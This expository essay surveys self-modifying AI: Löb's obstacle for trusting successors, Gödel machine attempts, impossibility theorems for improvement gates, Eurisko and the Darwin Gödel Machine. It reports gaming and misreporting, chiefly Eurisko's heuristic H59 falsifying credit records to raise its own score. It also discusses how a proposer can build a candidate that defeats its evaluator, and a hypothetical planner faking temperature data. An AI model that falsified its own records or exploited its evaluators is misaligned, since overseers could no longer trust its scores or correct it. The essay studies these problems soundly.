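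Fallenstein and Soares (2014) also show why a machine should not trust its successors too easily. They use a problem from Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), in which a machine must perform a task once, at any time. Suppose a controller has to flush the boiler. Each day it can flush it or leave the job to the next day's version, and it may choose either option once it proves that the flush will eventually happen.

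Suppose the axioms allow the step that Löb's theorem forbids. On Monday, the controller reasons that Tuesday's version will act only on a proof that the flush will happen. It concludes that the flush will happen, so it leaves the task to Tuesday's version. Tuesday's version leaves it to Wednesday's for the same reason, and so on. Every version has a proof that the flush will happen, but none flushes the boiler.

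This can't happen with the axioms T₂, T₁ and T₀, because the third generation has no successor to leave the task to. Parametric polymorphism also prevents it if the rule requires a flush within κ days whenever κ is greater than 0. The controller can't prove that κ isn't 1, and if κ is 1, the flush has to happen today.

The restriction also rules out some harmless delays. Even if Tuesday's version would flush the boiler, Monday's version could leave the task to it only after proving this directly from the code of Tuesday's version. Monday's version could not rely on the general fact that Tuesday's version acts on proofs.

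### Whether the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber writes that the Gödel machine "can rewrite and improve itself in arbitrary computable ways". Because a single proof must cover all the later effects of a rewrite, he concludes that all meta-levels collapse into one. Fallenstein and Soares reply that "the obstacles we have encountered apply to Gödel machines as well".

They give the example of a Gödel machine that is about to turn itself into a second Gödel machine with the same proof searcher. To turn itself instead into a third machine, whose searcher is very slightly different, it must prove that the third would earn at least as much utility as the second. The natural argument is that the third machine will also rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. But this argument works only if what the third machine proves is true, and the first machine cannot prove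 that in general.

Schmidhuber's claim and this objection are compatible. His target theorem covers every later rewrite, but the machine may be unable to *prove* it when its truth depends on theorems that a later version has yet to prove. His Global Optimality Theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because he proved it from outside the machine, assuming that the machine's target theorems would be true. The machine cannot prove this assumption from its own axioms.

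How much a rewrite depends on future proofs varies.

| Rewrite | Source of the benefit | Does the machine have to trust future proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| A subroutine gives the same results with less work, and the problem solver gets the saved time | Better actions by the problem solver | No |
| The proof searcher makes the same search at twice the speed | The same later rewrites, but sooner | Usually |
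| The proof searcher tries different proof techniques | Different later rewrites | Yes |
| A lever-pressing program that earns the highest possible reward replaces all the software | No other program could earn more | No |

In the top row, the machine can prove that the old and new subroutines return identical results. If the new one also returns them at the same steps, the proof searcher will make the same later rewrites in either case. The proof does not have to show whether those rewrites are good, because they affect both sides of the target theorem equally.

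A faster proof searcher seems just as harmless, but it helps by making later rewrites happen sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are improvements. To show that they are, the machine has to find the rewrites itself or trust proofs it has not yet seen.

The obstacle doesn't endanger the original goal, because a Gödel machine that can't prove a target theorem leaves itself unchanged. But it may prevent the machine from improving its proof searcher, which could be the improvement it needs most. The initial searcher can be extremely slow, and Schmidhuber relies on the machine's ability to replace that searcher.

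The obstacle is less absolute for a successor with limited time. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but such a successor can find only proofs up to a certain length. For any particular statement and length limit, T can prove that if the statement has a proof within that limit, it is true. If there is such a proof, T can use it to prove the statement, and if there is none, T can prove this by checking every possible text up to the limit. With an alphabet of two symbols and a limit of 100 symbols, this means checking about 2.5 × 10³⁰ texts.

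Logicians know much shorter proofs of some statements of this kind. For a machine with a known lifespan, the obstacle may therefore be the amount of computation a proof requires, but Schmidhuber allows the lifespan to be unknown.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* also objects that "Schmidhuber's swapping criterion is underspecified" for machines with limited computing power. For example, the criterion, which is the target theorem, does not specify how a machine could estimate the value of carrying on, which includes the value of every rewrite it has not yet found.

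### Whether a machine needs provable trust

Critics doubt that a self-improving machine would have to solve this problem. Software engineers already prove that complicated programs behave correctly, even though no method can decide this for every program. A machine could likewise consider only successors that are easy to verify. For example, it might divide the possible states of a house into a few hundred groups, list every possible move between groups, and check that no sequence of moves leads to a burst pipe.

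Defenders of the research reply that this works only when the verifier can trace what a program will do. The designers of version 1 can't trace the behaviour of version 1,000,000, which version 999,999 will design using methods nobody has thought of yet. They need a general argument that every version approves only safe successors, and version 1 needs the same argument to approve version 2.

Critics also point out that people trust their own later judgement without formal proof. But people don't make billions of changes to their own brains. A machine that did would need far more confidence in each change than ordinary judgement provides, unless it could detect and undo its mistakes.

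A compromise is to keep the proof checker unchanged and let the machine improve everything else. The machine would follow the checker's results without having to prove that they are correct. But the checker and its axioms would never improve, and the designers would need some way to stop the machine from changing them.

A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why this model should tell us more about future AI than a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions, or even the Chinese economy. If there are ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one will probably be irrelevant, and researchers might do better to wait until they know what advanced AI looks like.

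Yudkowsky concedes in his post that a realistic AI would work very differently from the agents in the draft. He defends the work with a comparison to chess, arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is too confused about the game to program an ordinary computer to play it. This justifies studying simple models, but it doesn't show that self-improvement resembles chess in this respect.

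Another commenter observed that a sophisticated agent needs some trust in its later reasoning even if it never rewrites itself. For example, a heating controller should wait for a weather forecast before choosing a plan because it expects to choose better with the forecast. This seems to me the best reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't mean the trust must come from a proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) consider it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs. In *Vingean Reflection*, they defend proof-based agents only as the best formal model then available of reasoning about smarter successors.

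### Probabilities in place of proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. An agent that thinks its successor's conclusions are very likely true does not need the step that the theorem rules out. But Armstrong did not show that such an agent would leave itself unchanged.

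Probabilities also bring a new difficulty, because new information can lower a high probability, whereas adding axioms in ordinary logic leaves existing theorems provable. A predecessor's favorable judgment of an action may therefore no longer apply once its successor knows more. Yudkowsky says this is why the draft's solutions do not extend to probabilistic agents.

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, can know those probabilities almost exactly. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability lies between a and b.

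The word "almost" avoids a paradox. Consider the sentence "The reasoner gives this sentence a probability below 0.5." If the probability were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that, so it would have to give the sentence a probability of 1. If it were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that the sentence was false and would have to give it a probability of 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, and the reasoner cannot be certain that it is exactly 0.5. Demski and colleagues note that this method would take too much computation for any real machine.

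*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes a reasoner that can be uncertain about mathematics and improves as it calculates. Its probabilities work like prices. If a ticket pays $1 when the millionth digit of π is 7, the reasoner might price it at $0.10 before calculating the digit.

A logical inductor must set prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited amount. This standard is weaker than the one in a traditional argument, which holds that a rational reasoner should never set prices that let a bookmaker win money from it with certainty. A bookmaker who had already calculated the digit could always do that.

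A reasoner that meets this standard gradually learns to trust its own later opinions. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90% now. This is a probabilistic substitute for the step from "the successor proves it" to "it is true". But the guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and a machine might make an irreversible rewrite while they are still poor.

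### Agents with no reason to change their decision rule

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version. Some agents lack this trust even though their goal never changes. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

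Before the toss, an agent that pays can expect to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying loses $10 and gains nothing, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore prefer to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this reason to rewrite. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning how the coin landed, so it pays. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately, while in UDT 1.1 it chooses its whole policy at once.

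An agent that makes each choice separately can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second try. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of 0.7 × $5 = $3.50, while pressing green has an expected value of 0.3 × $10 = $3. It may therefore press red both times and get $5 instead of $10.

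Demski and colleagues prove three theorems, which they present as mathematical sketches. Each concludes that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself.

| Agent | Main assumptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | Utility depends only on how the agent's policy behaves in effect | The agent chooses everything at once, so it has no later decision to trust |
| UDT 1.0 without coordination failures | The same, and a policy that is at least as good overall is at least as good in each response | The agent trusts its decisions because the theorem assumes they are good |
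| UDT 1.0 that reasons about its own decision rule | A rewrite changes just one response, and the agent can judge the value of its best choice without knowing what the choice is | Few real agents could judge this so accurately |

To prove the last theorem, suppose the agent could rewrite itself so that it would press green tomorrow. The theorem assumes that this is worth exactly as much as keeping its current program and pressing green tomorrow anyway. The agent also knows that if it keeps its program, it will choose the best action tomorrow by its own rule. That action will be at least as good as pressing green, so the agent gains nothing from the rewrite.

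This respects the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't have to predict tomorrow's action, though it must know how good that action will be, or at least not underestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the requirement almost violates the principle.

The theorem also allows a UDT agent, like Hibbard's agent, to be indifferent between rewriting itself and staying as it is. And the theorem covers only small rewrites. Demski and colleagues expect that agents that learn will always need some limit, because such an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time.

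They hope to replace the assumption of perfect knowledge with a version of logical induction. This requires the agent to ignore its poor early probabilities once it has better ones, but still keep commitments like the one in counterfactual mugging. They conjecture that some additional conditions will make this possible, but have not yet proved it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated working note, claims progress on this problem. It argues that if the agent underestimates the value of its future best choice by at most ε, rewriting can look better than not rewriting by at most ε. It also argues that, under further conditions, this apparent advantage shrinks to zero on average for an agent that keeps learning.

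No one appears to have reviewed the note's proofs. Even if they are correct, a long-run average error of zero is a weak guarantee for changes the agent can't undo. Suppose rewriting wrongly looks better by 1 only at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on. After a million steps, the average error is 0.000007, but the agent has had seven chances to make a permanent mistake.

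## Attempts to build a Gödel machine, and the improvements it must refuse

Schmidhuber published the Gödel machine as a design, without a working program. The best-documented attempt to build one took place in his group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) described what they had learned from it so far. Their implementation was unfinished, and they knew of no complete one before it.

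### New formulas for the same machine

Their paper, in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks), first changes the original formulas because a programmer could not easily turn them into code. The utility function adds up the rewards of all future steps, but the machine has no list of those steps. The target theorem compares setting the switchbit to 1 with leaving it at 0, but does not include the rewriting program that the bit starts. It is also unclear how the machine's memory should represent the outside world, the rewards and the machine's lifespan.

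The remedy is a concept from programming languages such as Lisp and Scheme. A continuation is a description of what a program will do next. For a heating controller, it might be "read the thermometer; if there is frost, start the boiler; otherwise wait". Each instruction leads from one state and continuation to the next, so the machine can calculate utility one instruction at a time:

u(s, c) = E[r(s, Env) + u(s′, c′)]

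Here s is a possible state of the machine, c is its continuation, r is the reward in that state, and s′ and c′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. The calculation ends when no instructions are left. The new target theorem compares two continuations:

u(s, "wait until time t, then run *switchprog*") > u(s, "carry on as usual")

The state s may contain a rewritten utility function, so whether the code protects the original goal depends on which version the programmer uses for scoring. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber use the machine's current u and r, and take only its beliefs about the world from s. They warn that if u and r also came from s, the machine could rewrite its utility function in arbitrary ways. It would then be like Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which installs a utility function that always returns 1.

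A Gödel machine can search for rewrites in two ways. It can derive theorems from its axioms until it reaches a target theorem. Or it can start with a candidate rewrite, such as an optimization that compilers already use, and try continuing with and without it on a copy of its state until it can show which is better or time runs out.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber call adding such a search to an existing program "always harmless". The search uses a fixed share of the processor's time, say 50%, and a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. But they warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will turn itself into a poor program. False axioms could have the same effect, so I think the addition is harmless only until the first rewrite.

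### Reading a program while it runs

Programmers once used self-modifying code to save memory, but mostly gave it up because its consequences were too hard to follow. In a chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest that automated reasoning may now be able to follow those consequences. A Gödel machine would need a language in which a running program can inspect and change every part of itself.

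An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. One simple way to give a Gödel machine full access to its own workings would be to write an interpreter for the language Scheme in Scheme itself, and run one copy inside another. This is slow, so Steunebrink and Schmidhuber invented a language with built-in commands for self-inspection and built a virtual machine, or simulated computer, to run it. They thought a Gödel machine should eventually use the basic instructions of a real processor, so that it could improve any compiled program. That would require axioms describing those instructions.

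*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by Muehlhauser, describes Sleight, a system Steunebrink had working by then. A compiler translates Scheme programs into Sleight code, which runs on a virtual machine. A running program can read and change all its variables and its call stack, which records the procedures it has started but not finished. Sleight keeps all code in variables, so the program can also rewrite its own code. It can read and change other programs running beside it too, as a Gödel machine's proof searcher must be able to do with the problem solver. A program can easily cripple itself, but Steunebrink said it could not crash the virtual machine.

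The program also has to be able to choose when to inspect itself. Steunebrink divided the virtual machine's work into very small blocks and allowed an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, this gave about 50 million opportunities to interrupt per second. By default, a program stops while another one examines it. The programmer can also let it continue, but a program that examines itself this way changes the state it is examining.

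Earlier languages of this kind used a "reflective tower", in which one interpreter runs another, which runs another, in theory without end. To change the rules by which it runs, a program moves up one level. Steunebrink objected that such a tower always contains more hidden state, so nobody can completely describe what the machine does. A Gödel machine needs that description for its axioms. Sleight therefore has a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, a design Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". The interpreter moves up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and moves down by putting the current state on the stack.

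### The missing proofs

Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved, but he had not finished the part of the system that would produce proofs. He was still writing a Sleight program that encoded the rules by which Sleight runs programs. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would cope. They commonly rely on their data staying the same while they run, but here the data would include the prover's own changing state. In the interview, he did not mention any target theorem that the system had proved. He was also working on a very different system, AERA, and thought that people might have to test and correct such systems as they grew, much as schools do with children.

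Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on the obstacle from Löb's theorem in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof in a logic called HOL, and gave it a way to infer φ from "φ has a proof in HOL". By assuming an additional axiom, that a certain enormous set exists, they could construct a model of HOL inside HOL4. A model is a mathematical structure in which all of HOL's theorems are true. They could then show that φ means the same inside the model as outside.

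As in the sequence T₂, T₁, T₀, the stronger axioms justify trust in the weaker ones but not in themselves. Fallenstein and Kumar also used an endless series of such assumptions to implement a technique related to parametric polymorphism, for verifying systems that replace themselves. Their software could be one component of a Gödel machine, but it has no problem solver and no goal.

No full implementation of a Gödel machine appears to exist as of October 2026, so there is no experimental evidence of how often one would find a rewrite it could justify. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe a system called Holon, but its design differs from that of a Gödel machine.

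### Improvements that have no proof

Even a finished Gödel machine would have to refuse some good rewrites. Schmidhuber attributes this to Gödel's discovery that consistent axioms for arithmetic leave some true statements unprovable. If a rewrite is useful but the machine's axioms can't prove it, the machine must ignore the rewrite, even with unlimited computing power. He adds that in some specially constructed environments the machine could never prove that any rewrite is useful.

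Suppose, for example, that a machine has a set of true axioms, T, and its first program searches endlessly for a contradiction in T, as a machine misled by a false axiom might. The search will earn nothing, while a rewrite that did other work would earn a reward of 500. To prove that the rewrite is better, the machine would have to prove that the search will never succeed. That amounts to proving that T is consistent, which the machine cannot do from T, so it keeps searching.

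Schmidhuber also cites the speed-up theorem of the computer scientist Manuel Blum. According to this theorem, some problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves them, another is much faster on almost all inputs. A Gödel machine could therefore never reach a best program for such a problem, and it could make only the speed-ups it could prove useful.

Limited time and memory rule out more rewrites, because the machine may not run for long enough to find the proofs.

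Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute, such as "outputs 1 when given 0", that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property. "Gives better answers than the present program" is usually such a property.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

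Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this kind of reasoning to gates. They call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. Their Theorem 1 states that no gate that always halts can be both.

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the present program outputs 0, so it scores 0. Someone then proposes a replacement that works as follows:

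This program runs the gate on the proposal that it replace the present program. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects.

The replacement has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The gate always halts, so the replacement does too, which leaves only two cases.

| Gate's decision | Replacement's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | The gate has accepted a program that is no better, so it is not sound |
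| Reject | 1 | The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete |

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also shows how to construct a program that defeats a given gate. They see this as a formal version of a familiar problem, in which the system that proposes updates learns to exploit the evaluator.

A weaker requirement is that the gate search a list of proposals and return one improvement if the list contains any. Theorem 2 states that this is impossible too, even if the searching program can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the first proposal runs the search and outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and all the other proposals are copies of the present program. If the search picks the first proposal, that program is no better than the present one. If the search picks a copy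 or reports that it found nothing, it has missed a real improvement.

Making the gate less predictable does not remove the problem. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right answer at least two times out of three for every pair of programs. A second gate could try every possible series of tosses and take the majority answer, which would always be right. Theorem 1 rules out this second gate because it doesn't use chance, so the first gate cannot exist either. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer could learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. If the gate changes with experience, each of its states has its own bad candidate.

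These are worst cases, and Moser and colleagues do not conclude that self-improvement is impossible or that useful gates cannot exist. Their construction fails if the gate scores only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, though the gate's guarantee then covers only that limited score. They extend Theorem 1 to many other scores, but only ones that depend on what a program computes and not on how fast it runs. The theorem therefore does not directly cover a Gödel machine whose utility penalizes computing time.

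### Why a sound proof gate misses infinitely many improvements

A gate can easily be sound but not complete by rejecting every rewrite, or complete but not sound by accepting every rewrite. Moser and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as the standard example of a more useful one-sided gate, which accepts a rewrite only with a proof. This gate is sound if its axioms are sound.

Theorem 1 does not show how much such a machine misses, because the proof searcher never has to reject a rewrite. Checking a finished proof always ends, but the searcher can keep looking for a proof as long as the machine runs. Moser and colleagues therefore use a different argument with the same score, which depends on whether a program outputs 1.

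They compare two lists of pairs, each pairing a present program with a replacement. The first list contains every pair for which the gate's axioms can prove that the replacement is better. A computer can produce this list by going through all possible texts and picking out the valid proofs. The second list contains every pair for which the replacement really is better. No computer can produce this list, because it would have to establish that each present program in it scores 0. Running a program that never stops can't establish this in a finite time, and no other general method exists.

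The two lists must therefore differ. Since the gate is sound, every pair on its list is also on the true list, so its list must omit some real improvements. It must omit infinitely many, because if it omitted only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand and have a program that produces the true list, which is impossible.

Suppose the present program searches for a contradiction in the axioms T and outputs 1 if it ever finds one, and the gate uses the same axioms. Infinitely many programs output 1 without searching, and all of them are better than the present program. The gate must refuse them all, because T cannot prove that the search will fail.

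With this score, the gate misses improvements only when it cannot prove that the present program scores 0. Any better program eventually outputs 1, and a record of its run up to that point proves that it does. The argument does not show that a machine controlling a boiler would have this problem. For an ordinary machine with limited time, the length of the proofs seems a more likely obstacle.

### Whether people face the same limit

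Schmidhuber is not worried by these limits. If a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, he writes, "humans cannot do much either".

This is true if the task is to produce a proof from the same axioms. A person who accepts only T can't prove that T is consistent either. But people don't usually wait for a proof before they change a program. An engineer who saw the machine searching for a contradiction in T would stop it, because mathematicians have long used such axioms without finding one. The engineer could be wrong, but would probably earn the 500 that the machine gives up.

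People also test a new program, watch it for a while and reinstall the old one if it does worse. Schmidhuber's comparison therefore holds for certainty but not for usefulness. A better comparison would be between a machine that requires proof before changing itself and one that requires only good evidence. The second could make more improvements but also more mistakes.

The Gödel machine is less rigid than this suggests, because its problem solver can learn without being rewritten and its proofs can be about *expected* utility. But the designers still have to supply axioms relating the machine's observations to the future.

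Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always halts. This leaves open whether people would decide better. If a program could exactly predict a reviewer's decisions, a candidate could run it and do the opposite of what the reviewer expected.

### What faster proof search cannot supply

Proofs about real programs used to take a great deal of work. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of methods and tools. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly.

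AI systems have made such work much easier. As of 2026, they can write long proofs in the language Lean, some of which establish new mathematical results. Lean's proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. The same approach works for programs if someone has specified exactly what the program should do. This would help a Gödel machine most with rewrites such as replacing a subroutine with a faster one that must return the same results.

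Moser and colleagues published a Lean version of their main theorems, so a proof checker can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions. Readers still have to decide whether the definitions are the right ones, for example whether a program that outputs 1 is a good model of a better AI system.

A Gödel machine's axioms about the world raise the same difficulty. Suppose a heating controller tries to prove that it can switch off the boiler for four hours without letting the bedrooms fall below 16 °C. The bedrooms are at 20 °C, and an axiom states that they lose 1 °C an hour, so the proof is easy. But a window is open, and the rooms actually lose 2 °C an hour, so they fall to 12 °C. A faster prover would reach the same wrong conclusion because the axiom is false.

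The designers could replace this axiom with a range of possible rates and let the controller measure the actual one. But they would still have to choose the range, describe how reliable the thermometer is, and say how often people open windows.

The goal also has to be a formula before the machine can prove anything about it. For a heating controller, the designers can score temperatures and gas bills, but for a system meant to give good advice, nobody has a formula for what good advice is. A better prover can derive more consequences from the formula the designers choose, but it cannot determine whether they chose the right one.

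## Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine: test scores instead of proofs

Programmers who wanted a working self-modifying program have mostly judged its changes by a score instead of a proof. A score needs no axioms about the world because it measures how the new code performed when run. But the score is only a proxy for the goal, and the code being tested may be able to influence it, as happened in one of the earliest programs of this kind.

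### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games, and for better heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding those ideas. Eurisko stored every idea as a record with named slots, including Worth, a number up to 1,000 that rose or fell with experience. In a space-battle game, for example, simulations showed that enough armour made ships invulnerable to energy guns, so the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100.

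Another slot named the record's creator. The science writer George Johnson reports that these slots all contained Lenat's name at first, but that more and more came to contain the name of a heuristic.

Heuristics were records too, so Eurisko could use one to change another. It once generalized a heuristic called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was no more often useful, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, tried them out, and kept one and a variant of another.

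Eurisko was less successful at changing its own program. The programming language Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether two objects have the same contents. One of Eurisko's heuristics was to replace any function with a faster one that could often do the same job. When Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code, it occasionally improved the code but usually introduced a bug. When it tried to change the code that controlled its search, it always introduced bugs.

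### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard that Lenat put there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

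H59 falsified Eurisko's record of which heuristics had contributed to good discoveries. It didn't change what Eurisko counted as success, since heuristics that had contributed were still supposed to get a high Worth. Protecting only the formula for Worth would therefore not have been enough. The protected code would also have had to control what could write to that record.

Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. By luck, this was one of the first heuristics Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

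Lenat was a further safeguard. Every morning, after Eurisko had run overnight on the space-battle game, he removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. Eurisko's fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, and Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. His account of H59 is hard to check because, according to LessWrong's page on Eurisko, nobody released the code or technical specifications until his death in 2023.

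The winning fleets also exploited loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat did not object, because he wanted to win the tournament, not learn about real warfare. H59 also came from a search for high scores, but there the score was only a stand-in for useful discoveries.

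### Protected code as an alternative to proof

Schmidhuber wanted as few fixed parts as possible. He objected that traditional learning algorithms are hardwired, so the method that makes the improvements cannot itself improve. Lenat, by contrast, protected some code from any change, however good the reason for it.

Protected code keeps working even if the rest of the system reasons badly, which suited a program whose edits to itself were usually bugs. It also can't remove itself because of a misleading proof from a false axiom. Like a fixed proof checker, though, it never improves, so its designers have to get it right or be able to correct it themselves.

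Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has looked for a design that lets a system change itself radically but keep its goal. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008) discusses what he called "goal drift", in which the side effects of a system's revisions to its code gradually change its goals. The Fahrenheit mistake would be a sudden case of this.

*GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) proposes a structure that designers could wrap around many kinds of AI system. It separates goal evaluation from the part that improves itself, and a specialized AI component estimates probabilities. In a heating controller built this way, the planner could rewrite itself every night. A separate component would predict the bedroom temperatures that each new planner would produce, and another would score them by the original utility function, which the planner could not edit to raise its score.

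Goertzel argues informally that the design *may* preserve the initial goals, but offers no proof that it will. The scores would also be only as accurate as the predictions. If the planner could falsify the temperature records that the predictor learns from, it could get a good score for cold bedrooms, much as H59 got credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Goertzel's later paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), also considers letting goals change in a controlled way.

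In some simple cases, a small piece of fixed code is enough for a mathematical guarantee. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies a program that learns a rule by asking a teacher questions and must determine when it can safely stop. The part that proposes questions may be rewritten at any time, but a protected check accepts a question only if its answer doesn't follow from earlier answers.

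Suppose the hidden rule adds a fixed subset of a number's last three binary digits and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The program has queried 3, which is 011 in binary, and 5, which is 101. It now proposes 6, which is 110. Adding 011 and 101 digit by digit, without carrying, gives 110, so the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5. The check replaces 6 with 1, which is 001. The three answers then determine the rule for every number.

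A badly rewritten proposer can waste time, but it cannot make the program stop too early. This guarantee depends on the designers knowing what form the hidden rule takes, and Lu proved that no general procedure can always extract the necessary information from arbitrary programs. It also depends on an exact test for whether a question is informative. There is no such test for whether a new version of a large program is better, so the builders of such systems use benchmarks.

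### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) presented as an attempt to build a Gödel machine that requires evidence from tests instead of the proof Schmidhuber required. They argue that, in practice, most changes to an AI system cannot be proven to help. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

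The Darwin Gödel Machine is a growing collection of coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its instructions, tools and workflow. The language model stays fixed, so an agent that edits itself changes only the program. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

The agents are kept in an archive, which initially contains only the first one. Each new agent is made in four steps:

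1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and agents that already have many working children are less likely.
2. The language model reads the parent's logs from the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child takes the benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, and otherwise the system discards it.

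Suppose one agent scores 50% and has four working children, while another scores 30% and has one. If an agent's chance of becoming a parent were exactly proportional to its score divided by its number of working children, the second agent would be 2.4 times as likely to become one. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen.

A child can therefore join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues allowed this because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. The line of agents leading to the best one on the SWE-bench benchmark included two such drops. A rule that accepted only immediate gains would have ended that line at the first drop. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only after proving that later gains would outweigh it.

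### What the scores show

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in existing Python projects. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version from which people had removed tasks they considered unsolvable. The other benchmark, Polyglot, contains programming exercises in several languages. The system made 80 new agents for each benchmark, and a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

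| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with a newer language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

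The best agents could view selected lines of a file and replace part of the text without overwriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions. In one, the first agent made all the changes to later agents, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change made further improvement harder.

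The agent's score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified is not a reliable estimate of how many software problems it could fix. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. After the audit, Epoch AI, a research organization, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

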